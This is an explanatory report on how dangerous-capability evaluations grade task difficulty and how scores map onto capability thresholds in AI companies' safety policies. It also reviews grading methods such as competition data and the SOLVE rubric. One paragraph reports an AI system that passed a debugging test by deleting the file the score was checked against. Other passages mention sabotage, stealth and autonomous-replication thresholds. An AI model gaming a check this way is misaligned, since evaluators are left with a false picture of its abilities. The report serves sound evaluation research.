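# Difficulty scales in dangerous-capability evaluations and the thresholds of responsible scaling policies

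## How dangerous-capability tests feed company decisions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as finding security flaws in software or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during training and before release, and the results influence how tightly a company guards a model and whether it releases the model at all. Many of these companies have published the rules they intend to follow. Such a document is often called a responsible scaling policy (RSP), the title Anthropic uses for its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* serve the same purpose.

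A responsible scaling policy ties a level of capability to a decision, while a dangerous-capability test produces scores on tasks that vary widely in difficulty. To apply the policy to the scores, someone first has to grade the tasks by difficulty and say which grade corresponds to the level in the policy.

### The tests and the policies

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the tests, distinguishes whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm from whether it has a propensity to do so. It defines extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Dangerous-capability evaluations are deliberately limited to the first question. The paper advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses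 it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. A model that refuses every harmful request may still have the capability, and a thief or a persistent user may find a way round the refusals. In the paper's scheme, the test results go into a risk assessment, which informs decisions about whether to delay or pause training, whether to release the model, how to secure it and what to tell outsiders.

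Responsible scaling policies developed alongside the tests. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, defines an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue releasing or scaling up models until those protections improve. METR wanted every policy to cover limits (the observations that would signal danger), protections, evaluation procedures, the response when a model passes a limit, and accountability. Anthropic (2026), looking back on its first policy, describes the principle as an if-then commitment to bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level.

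METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, nine of which use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which a policy calls for a different decision or stronger safeguards. Lawmakers have adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities.

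A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that a system must not increase the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to evaluate reliably at present. They therefore advise companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk thresholds to help set them.

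### The gap between a score and a threshold

Companies tend to define their capability thresholds by what people could do with a model's help. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This threshold specifies a type of person, a type of weapon and an amount of help, but no test tasks.

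In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes the usual form of evaluation results. Testers run each task several times and calculate the percentage of successful attempts at each level of difficulty. If a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at the easy tasks and 20% at the hard ones, those scores alone don't show whether an undergraduate could now make a weapon with its help. Irregular therefore treats capability measurement as one half of a risk assessment and threat modelling as the other. A threat model describes who could cause which harm, and by what route, with a model's help. Without one, an assessor has no basis for saying that a given score is worrying. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to measure dangerous capabilities that allows comparison across companies, starts from the same premise.

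Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In the July 2026 edition of its policy, Anthropic states that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

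Companies have to make decisions even when test results are inconclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the level its framework labels Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not yet classified the model, but according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

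### Working back from the decision

A test that misses a dangerous capability may lead a company to release a model it should have held back. A test that is too strict leads to needless restrictions, and people who have seen it raise false alarms may stop trusting it by the time a real danger appears. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) make both points in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* and propose writing the test's tasks last to address these problems. The designers first identify the decision that the results will inform. They then describe the threat model and one or more specific risk scenarios, pick out the capability that matters most in those scenarios, and set the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues worked at Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and their examples come from cybersecurity.

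In their running example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system, and fears that it would enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. The designers first ask how the test results will be used. An automatic system might turn them directly into a verdict, or specialists might consider them alongside other inputs. In the example, experts analyse the results and make an informed decision. The decision maker cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction, so the designers can leave out irrelevant scenarios, such as an attack on a nuclear plant if the state has none.

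The designers next define a threat model by narrowing the decision maker's original concern from any developer to insiders, meaning developers who work for the infrastructure operators. The threat model still covers all types of infrastructure. A risk scenario then makes it concrete by adding details such as the class of target and the time frame.

The choice of insiders shapes the third step, in which the designers look for the critical capability. Gekker and colleagues recommend concentrating on capabilities that remove a bottleneck for the attacker, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attack grow substantially in scale. General programming skill does not qualify here because the insiders already have it. Basic knowledge of the infrastructure and skill at scouting a target from outside do not qualify either, because an insider already knows the place and would probably act from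 within its network. Insiders lack the ability to carry out the attack itself, so for this example Gekker and colleagues choose the ability to move from one machine to others inside the network while still being able to run harmful code.

The fourth step is to set the threshold. Code that ordinary security software would catch before it did any harm probably poses little danger to a monitored network, so one possible threshold is the ability to generate harmful code with a high probability of escaping standard security products. In their working version, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at a system that can generate code that spreads through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. The designers can tailor the test to the security products that infrastructure operators in that state must use. The threshold also determines how difficult the tasks should be. Some should be at the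 threshold and others within a margin of it, so that the experts can see when a model is approaching the threshold as well as when it has passed it.

Gekker and colleagues assume the 10% rather than derive it, and its implications depend heavily on the scenario. If an insider could make ten independent attempts without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the first failure exposed the insider, the chance would stay at 10%. A decision maker might accept one of these figures and reject the other. The paper's authors insist that people settle such disagreements while designing the evaluation, before there is a score to argue about.

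A weakness of the example is that the threshold describes what the AI system's own code achieves, while the original worry was about a person using the system. An insider might correct the system's mistakes and succeed more often than the system does alone, or an inexperienced insider might fail to make use of code that works in a test. A human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it, would address the worry more directly. Gekker and colleagues list such trials among the types of evaluation a designer can choose, but they do not say which type the insider case calls for.

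A task on the right subject can still measure the wrong thing. Gekker and colleagues consider a test of vulnerability research, the work of finding and analysing security weaknesses in computer systems. The model receives flawed code and must use the flaw to obtain hidden information. If the model saw the task in training, it may simply recall the answer. If the task is new but the model can search the internet, it may find a published description of the flaw, and a pass then shows only that it can exploit what others have discovered. Cutting off the internet prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. The same success rate would mean something different in each of these three set-ups.

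### Concrete and general scales

A difficulty scale is any ordering of test tasks by how hard they are. Gekker and colleagues include "explicit and clear difficulty" in their list of what makes an evaluation useful. The scale may be based on a framework such as an RSP, or it may be a general one with labels like easy, medium and hard. They write that "the more concrete and specific the scale, the better data the evaluation yields," but they add that this depends on how the results enter the wider decision. At a minimum, they want it to be easy to understand how a task's difficulty relates to the capability threshold.

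In the insider case, if the experts are told that the system succeeded on a third of its attempts at the hard tasks, they cannot tell whether those tasks lie above or below what an insider would need unless the designers explain what "hard" means. A concrete scale, whose steps have stated meanings, avoids this problem. If each step named the kind of security product that the system's code had evaded, the experts could compare the result with the threshold directly, because the threshold refers to the same products. A coarse scale, which has a few broad labels, leaves that comparison to the readers, who may well make it differently from one another.

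Gekker and colleagues do not spell out which decisions can be made with a coarse scale. Their example suggests that experts who study each attempt in detail can supply some of the meaning that the labels lack, whereas an automatic rule that blocks deployment at a certain score depends on the scale alone. Easy, medium and hard are probably also enough for someone deciding only whether a model deserves a closer look. Gekker and colleagues also point out that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat model.

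They add that, for a task's difficulty to be clear, designers should work out every kind of output that would count as a pass, so that they can be confident the model has no easier route than the intended one. In one case they cite, the task was to debug a program, and the score depended on matching the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, returned an empty output and earned a nearly perfect score. Any difficulty grade for that task would have described work the system never did. The requirement is sensible but hard to meet. A designer may be able to list all the passing outputs for a short puzzle, but a complete list seems out of reach for an open-ended attack on a realistic network, so the stated difficulty of such a task is only an estimate.

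All of this is advice from practitioners. Gekker and colleagues call their work a perspective paper, draw on published evaluations and their experience of building them, and leave experimental validation to future work. They did not, for example, grade the same tasks on both a concrete and a general scale to see which led to better decisions. The case for concrete scales therefore rests on their reasoning, which is strong where a threshold already refers to something a test can reproduce, such as a security product.

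The link between test results and company decisions is weaker when the difficulty scale has to come from a responsible scaling policy (RSP), because the policy's levels may not be concrete enough for a test. For example, a level defined as significant help to a person with an undergraduate degree specifies the person, but the test designers must still choose which tasks represent that help and how hard those tasks should be.

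## What the levels in company safety policies measure

Most levels in responsible scaling policies describe the harm that a model would bring within someone's reach, so they don't work as a scale of task difficulty. Gekker and colleagues mention such a policy framework as one possible basis for a difficulty scale. If its levels did describe difficulty, testers could label each task with the level it represents, and a pass would lead directly to a decision.

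### The levels in force

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers novel ones. The third covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets, if they are capable enough of independent action and deception that they could plausibly carry out sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research, for now mainly AI research. None is specifically about cyberattacks.

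The sabotage threshold depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. Anthropic heads the list "capability or usage threshold". The same model could fall below the sabotage threshold when customers use it to draft letters and above it when the company lets it help train its successor, so no test of the model alone could establish whether it had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in each of the three areas it tracks. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

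| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, so that they can create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
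| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

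These definitions date from April 2025, and OpenAI plans to replace them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds it had imagined. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported at the end of September that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its new training practices, which may or may not be the same document. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage of development. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework yet, so this section examines the 2025 definitions.

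Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is based on critical capability levels. The company sets these by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. In September 2025, the company sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added tracked capability levels, which cover significant risks that may arise at lower capability. There are two so far, one for CBRN threats and one for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances.

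Google DeepMind's tracked level for CBRN may be only slightly lower than its critical level. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at the research organisation GovAI points out that both levels describe enabling actors with low to medium resources to mount an attack. The tracked level refers to "significant" harm and the critical level to "severe" harm, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain the difference. A designer asked to write a test task for each level would have no clear reason to make one harder than the other.

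The same commentary calls the stealth level vague. A model reaches it when nobody can rule out that its capabilities significantly undermine human control. Whether a model reaches the level therefore depends partly on the quality of the evidence, and a model placed above it because of poor tests could drop below it after better ones.

### Two definitions in parts

The table below splits three threshold definitions into parts, which makes it easier to see what a test task could represent. The three are OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which a model can reach by either of two routes, and Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

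| Part | OpenAI: zero-day exploits | OpenAI: novel attacks | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Anthropic: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A model with tools | A model | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes |
| Task | Find flaws of all severity levels and write working exploits | Devise and carry out a novel strategy from start to finish | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Design a novel agent and deploy it, from start to finish |
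| Target, or type of weapon | Many hardened real-world critical systems | Hardened targets | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Weapons that could have consequences as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Human help | None | A high-level goal | People do the work, and the model significantly helps them | The team does the work, and the model stands in for scarce expertise |
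| Baseline | None stated | Existing strategies, implied by "novel" | None stated | The same team with only the AI models of 2023, which would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |

### What a cyber test can represent

Several parts of the Critical cyber threshold translate easily into a test. Testers can represent the absence of human help by starting the model and not intervening. They can give it tools and state a high-level goal in one sentence. They can also build an isolated network from real software with strong security settings, which covers part of what "hardened" and "real-world" mean.

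Zero-day flaws are harder to test for. A designer who plants a flaw in a program knows the answer and can score attempts automatically, but the planted flaw may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of expert review. The designer can instead have the model search current software for flaws that nobody has found. Any flaw it finds is then a real zero-day, but a failure is hard to interpret because there may have been nothing to find.

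In the phrase "all severity levels", severity mainly refers to how much damage a flaw allows, rather than how hard it is to find. A severe flaw can be much easier to find than a minor one. If the phrase is taken literally, a model that found only the most severe flaws would not meet the threshold, which OpenAI presumably doesn't intend.

No single task can show whether a model can break into "many" hardened critical systems. Suppose testers draw ten systems at random from a list of 2,000, and a model breaks into three of them. The best estimate is that it could break into about 600 of the 2,000. Most people would call that many, even though the model would fail to break into the other 70%. With only ten systems tested, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, or roughly 130 to 1,300 systems. In practice the estimate is even less reliable, because there is no agreed list of hardened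 critical systems to draw from. Testers choose the systems they can obtain and set up, and a success rate on those doesn't extend to the rest without further argument.

The "or" in the definition also creates a difficulty, because two models with different abilities could both be Critical. One might find unknown software flaws very quickly but plan a long attack badly, and the other might do the reverse. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it restated both ways of reaching it without indicating which one its results pointed to.

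### What a weapons test can represent

The actor in Anthropic's non-novel threshold is a person, whom testers can represent by recruiting volunteers with science degrees for a human uplift trial. The amount of help is harder to specify. Suppose the model raises the share of people who complete a laboratory task from 2% to 6% in one trial and from 40% to 60% in another. The share triples in the first trial and grows by only half in the second, but the second increase is larger in percentage points, 20 compared with 4. Either result might count as significant help, and Anthropic's definition doesn't specify which comparison matters or how large the difference has to be.

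The comparison group, which works without the model, also needs a rule about which tools its members may use. OpenAI's High threshold for biology sets the baseline as unlimited access to the tools of 2021, but Anthropic's non-novel threshold has no such rule. If the group may use the latest search engines and rival AI models, the model's measured benefit shrinks as those tools improve, even though the model hasn't changed.

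In its account of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the non-novel threshold CB-1 and summarises it as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. The policy itself refers to significant help, and covers deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining one. An evaluation designer who worked from the summary could leave out the deployment stage.

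Responsible testers won't have volunteers make a weapon, so they rely on harmless substitutes and on questions. The biological evaluations that OpenAI described in 2025 cover acquiring sensitive information across five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory processes. Such questions can represent the knowledge that a novice lacks, but not the skill, equipment and patience the novice would also need.

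Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a much clearer baseline. It depends on whether a model would let a capable team do without a kind of specialist who is extremely rare, and test designers can at least compare the model's work with that of such specialists. The main obstacle is the phrase "end-to-end". Anthropic lists design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination as possible parts of the work. If a team with the model had an 80% chance of success at each of these four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of completing all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The team would do better if it could notice a failure and repeat the stage, but repeating stages would help little if early errors stayed hidden until the end. Separate scores for each stage are therefore not enough to estimate the team's chance of completing all four.

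*Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, describes Anthropic's tests for the novel threshold as measuring whether models can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. Acceleration differs from substitution because a team whose model makes a leading specialist twice as fast still has to recruit the specialist, and the threshold concerns teams that no longer need to. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic reported in May 2026. Such a task tests design and has little to do with the later stages.

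The novel threshold has also changed. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for capabilities that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. The current definition refers to a well-resourced team and specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, and the company revised the wording as recently as May 2026 to fit the threat better. These revisions may well be improvements, but a 2025 judgement that a model was "close to the threshold" can't simply be carried over to 2026.

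### An order without distances

The levels are ordered by danger, and task difficulty follows that order only roughly. OpenAI's Critical level calls for stricter treatment than High, and Anthropic recommends a higher industry-wide standard of protection for novel weapons than for non-novel ones. In cybersecurity, difficulty follows the order fairly well, since a model that can break into many hardened systems can presumably break into reasonably hardened ones. It follows less well in biology, because OpenAI's High level concerns help for beginners and its Critical level concerns help for experts. A model that advises experts very well on molecular design but guides beginners poorly in the laboratory could meet the Critical definition without meeting the High one.

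Even where the order holds, the levels don't show how far apart they are. A model that has passed High but not reached Critical may be just above High or just below Critical, and OpenAI's definitions give no unit for the difference. It also makes no sense to ask whether the step from High to Critical is larger in biology than in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is a partial exception. It is a ratio, five times the 2024 pace of progress, so a company that had doubled its pace could say it was partway to the limit. But the ratio describes a company's progress over several months, and turning it into a set of test tasks requires further assumptions.

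Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by how far a model could be scaled up before it reached the danger level. Anthropic later reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It dropped the figure in October 2024. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The company also assesses a model's "proximity" to a level, but gives no unit for it in its account of the process.

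Levels are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI could rate a model Critical for biology because it produced a known, regulated agent without human intervention, which would not by itself meet Anthropic's definition of its novel-weapons threshold. A model could pass Anthropic's threshold by replacing a rare specialist on a team of recent PhDs, whereas OpenAI's other route to a Critical rating refers to helping an expert. The two thresholds also refer to different amounts of harm. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold to compare with OpenAI's.

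OpenAI uses nearly the same capability definitions in two documents that describe very different levels of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The second and third tiers for cyber and CBRN risks in that document repeat the High and Critical definitions from the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, while the *Preparedness Framework* refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

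Levels with the same label are not necessarily equivalent across domains. High in biology concerns help to a novice, while High in self-improvement concerns help to professional AI researchers. The two levels have the same place in OpenAI's procedure, so a table that lists a model as High in both areas shows which rules apply, but not that the model solved equally hard problems in each.

### How AI Safety Levels changed

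Anthropic's best-known labels, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), come closest to looking like a ladder. In its first policy, in September 2023, an ASL was both a category of model and the set of safeguards that such a model required. Under that usage, someone could sensibly speak of an "ASL-3 model" and might then have written "ASL-3 tasks" to detect one.

In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two meanings. From then on, an ASL referred only to a group of technical and operational safeguards, and new capability thresholds indicated when a model needed them. Anthropic made this change because it wanted to apply safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model, since one model may be dangerous in biology and harmless elsewhere.

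The same revision changed the 2023 policy's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. Anthropic now judged that this ability, at the level it had first considered, would not require ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. The company had changed its view of the danger, but the capability was as hard to achieve as before, so anyone who had used "ASL-3" as a grade of difficulty would have had to regrade tasks that had not changed.

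In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for the next ASL by the time it developed models at the current one. Its reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In the 2026 policy, Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe the protections it has in place for existing models, but it no longer defines future levels by a list of controls, an approach it found "overly rigid". It prefers to specify what sort of argument a developer should make about the risk. Nobody could infer a capability from an ASL under the current plans, because ASL-3 appears beside two thresholds that concern very different people and tasks. Anthropic intends to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for non-novel weapons, and to apply protections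 at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses for novel weapons.

OpenAI also cut back its levels, for a different reason. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four: low, medium, high and critical. The 2025 edition dropped the lower two because, OpenAI explained, they played no operational part in its work. It makes sense for a policy to drop levels that don't affect what the company must do. But the change also removes the part of the scale that would give evaluators early warning, although two such broad labels would not have given much.

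The *Frontier Governance Framework* restores a lower tier but makes it very wide. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Tier 1 runs from assistance no better than public resources to material technical help with active operations that use known methods. In the CBRN table, it runs from a minimal advantage over a search engine to minor help for experts. A model could therefore improve a great deal without leaving Tier 1. OpenAI describes the tiers as a way to quantify capabilities, but the descriptions contain no quantities. They do include examples, such as successful troubleshooting for a non-specialist in Tier 2, and a designer could build a task more easily from an example than from a definition.

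### A target without a ladder

A policy level still helps test designers. It identifies the actor to imitate, the kind of target to build and the amount of human help to allow, and it rules out many irrelevant tasks. For instance, a test of how well a model explains textbook chemistry to professors has no bearing on Anthropic's non-novel threshold. In Gekker and colleagues' terms, the level gives the point near which some tasks should lie.

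The levels below a threshold are undefined, and the parts of the threshold's definition don't combine into a scale that could supply them. For example, two models could both fall short of OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold in different ways. One finds and exploits an unknown flaw without any help, but only in a lightly defended system. The other defeats a hardened system, but only after a person has pointed it to the faulty component. The first works more independently, while the second can defeat a harder target. OpenAI's definition gives no way to decide which is closer to Critical, or whether either is close. An evaluator who wants to rank them has to decide, without guidance from the policy, how much weight to give a hint compared with a stronger defence.

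Anthropic's early policy did contain one concrete step of this kind. It specified that tests of autonomy would use tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Testers could check that difficulty by timing people. Anthropic moved away from prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because they might miss emerging risks or be too cautious relative to the real threshold, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Those are good reasons not to write a fixed test into a policy, but evaluators still need to grade the tasks, and they can revise a grading more quickly than a company can revise its policy.

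## Ways of grading how hard a task is

Evaluators can grade how hard a task is by studying it or by seeing how well people do on it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which presents a scoring system for cybersecurity challenges, calls these approaches judgement and experiment. Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which teams attack deliberately flawed programs to find hidden text, called the flag, which they submit for points. These challenges suit tests of AI models because a program can check the answer and because people have already attempted them.

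### Authors' labels and competition points

The method that takes the least work is to have whoever wrote the task grade it. They call it easy, medium or hard, or give it a number of points. NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from the CSAW competition, uses the challenge writers' points, which run from 1 to 500. Points are less precise than they look because they have no unit. A 400-point challenge doesn't necessarily take twice the skill or time of a 200-point one.

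Combining tasks from several sources creates a bigger problem. A competition for school pupils and one for professionals will both label some challenges "easy", and a pooled test would put those challenges in the same class. Points can also measure different things, because some competitions fix them in advance while others lower a challenge's points as more teams solve it.

For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), experts sorted tasks into Strawman, Easy, Medium and Hard, and compared them with public tasks to keep the labels consistent. A Medium task takes several steps, such as combining two exploits. The reported success rates were 40% for operational security (staying hidden and hard to identify) and 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities. The model may have been much better at hiding than at exploiting flaws, or the exploitation tasks may have been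 harder. To tell which, a reader would need to know that "Medium" means the same in both areas, and only the experts' judgement supports that.

### Counting solvers and timing the first solve

Evaluators can grade a challenge's difficulty by competition results instead of its author's opinion. They can count the teams that solved it or use the first solve time, which is the time until the first team solves it. Cybench, a set of challenges published in 2024, uses first solve times from four competitions. Gekker and colleagues accept that this measure worked well for Cybench's tasks but doubt that it carries over to others.

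One reason is that some solutions take a long time to run. Some cryptography challenges require brute force, where a program tries possible keys until one works. If a team understands such a challenge after 30 minutes and its program then runs for six hours, the first solve time is six and a half hours, even though the challenge took only half an hour of thought. Irregular adds that some attacks on a program's memory rarely work, so a team may have to repeat a finished attack many times.

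Teams' choices also distort the first solve time. The clock starts when the organisers release the challenge, whether or not anyone is working on it. Teams may attempt more valuable challenges first, leave a subject to the one member who knows it, or be asleep in another time zone. If the strongest teams spend three hours on other challenges and then solve this one in 40 minutes, its first solve time may be as long as 3 hours 40 minutes.

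Both of these effects make a task look harder than it is. A large field of entrants makes it look easier, because the first solve time is the fastest team's time and tends to fall as more teams, or better ones, take part. The same challenge would probably be solved sooner at a big international event than at a small local one, so first solve times from different competitions are hard to compare.

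Counting solvers avoids the problem of slow programs, but the count still depends on who entered. At DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition, 2,073 teams registered and 1,424 solved at least one challenge. A challenge that 100 teams solved has a success rate of 4.8% or 7.0%, depending on which total the evaluator uses. The hardest challenges, which matter most for dangerous capabilities, have the least data. The figure is unreliable when only a handful of teams solve a challenge, and a challenge that nobody solves has no first solve time.

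Grading a new task this way also requires a new competition with enough players, which is expensive. The competition makes the task public, so later models may see it in training. And a competition that lasts a weekend can't produce a first solve time longer than a weekend. Meanwhile, the best models went from single-digit success rates on the existing Cybench tasks to practically 100% in about two years, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a 2026 extension of its scoring system.

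### Scored rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement of difficulty into smaller questions. Irregular's SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits), published as version 0.5 in 2025, grades challenges that require finding a flaw in available code and writing an exploit for it. The evaluator studies the challenge and its intended solution, then scores the items in the table below. Formulas convert the item scores into four component scores, each from 0 to 10.

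| Component | What the evaluator considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaws are, how many types there are, and whether they lie within one function or arise between programs on different machines |
| Exploit development | How hard the exploit's main logic is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver |
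| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the challenge needs beyond ordinary security research, for example in cryptography |

Irregular combines the four scores with a variation of a smooth maximum, a function whose result stays close to its largest input. It gives a formula of this kind for SOLVE+. For component scores c₁ to cₙ, the combined score is

ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)).

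A component with a score of 0 adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum, and the last term removes it again. Each extra point multiplies a component's contribution by about 2.7, so a component scored 7 counts about 55 times as much as one scored 3. An earlier notice, also titled *Introducing SOLVE+*, states that the method of combining scores is the same as in the original SOLVE. Applied to SOLVE's four components, the formula gives these results:

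| Four component scores | Plain average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 3, 0 | 3.25 | 7.0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

Irregular suggests dividing the scale at 4, 7 and 9. A newcomer to security research can solve an easy challenge (below 4), an experienced researcher a medium one (4 to 6.9), and an expert a hard one (7 to 8.9). Challenges from 9 to 10 usually require top skills. The challenge in the table's first row counts as hard, though its plain average would fall in the easy range. This makes sense because a solver who can't get past the most difficult part can't finish the challenge. The challenge in the third row also counts as hard although none of its components reaches 7, so several moderate obstacles can add up to a hard challenge.

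Irregular checked SOLVE scores against 16 challenges it had chosen from DownUnderCTF 2023. It used R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was about 0.79 against the authors' labels, 0.83 against the logarithm of the number of solvers and 0.72 against the logarithm of the first solve time. R² between the number of solvers and the first solve time was 0.88, and Irregular didn't expect any predictor to do better. For the one challenge that nobody solved, it set the first solve time at 48 hours, the length of the competition.

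These results are encouraging, but the test was small. Even if the 16 challenges are treated as a random sample, a standard 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.57 to 0.94, so we can't tell from the three figures which measure SOLVE predicts best. The challenges also ranged from beginner level to hard, and it's easier to separate those extremes than to tell a 6 from a 7. Irregular considers SOLVE comparable to the authors' own labels as a predictor. The main advantage it claims for SOLVE over labels is that scores from different sources can be compared, which a check within one competition couldn't test.

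SOLVE can score only a complete challenge, because the same flaw can be easy or hard to use in different settings. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, has no SOLVE score by itself. An evaluator would also need to know the attacker's goal and starting information. A hint may make the challenge much easier, and if the vulnerable program runs with few privileges, the attacker may need to find a second flaw.

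Evaluators also have to know a flaw before they can grade it, so they can't use SOLVE to grade a search for flaws that nobody has found. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold refers to that kind of search. Experts could score such a flaw after a model found it, but they couldn't set the difficulty of the test in advance.

Irregular lists other weaknesses. Experts may score the same challenge differently, some formulas are too sensitive or not sensitive enough, and a few of the 16 challenges had scores well out of line with the competition results. Reverse-engineering challenges caused part of this mismatch. They have no flaw to discover, so Irregular gave them a zero for vulnerability discovery, which led to unexpected scores for some of them.

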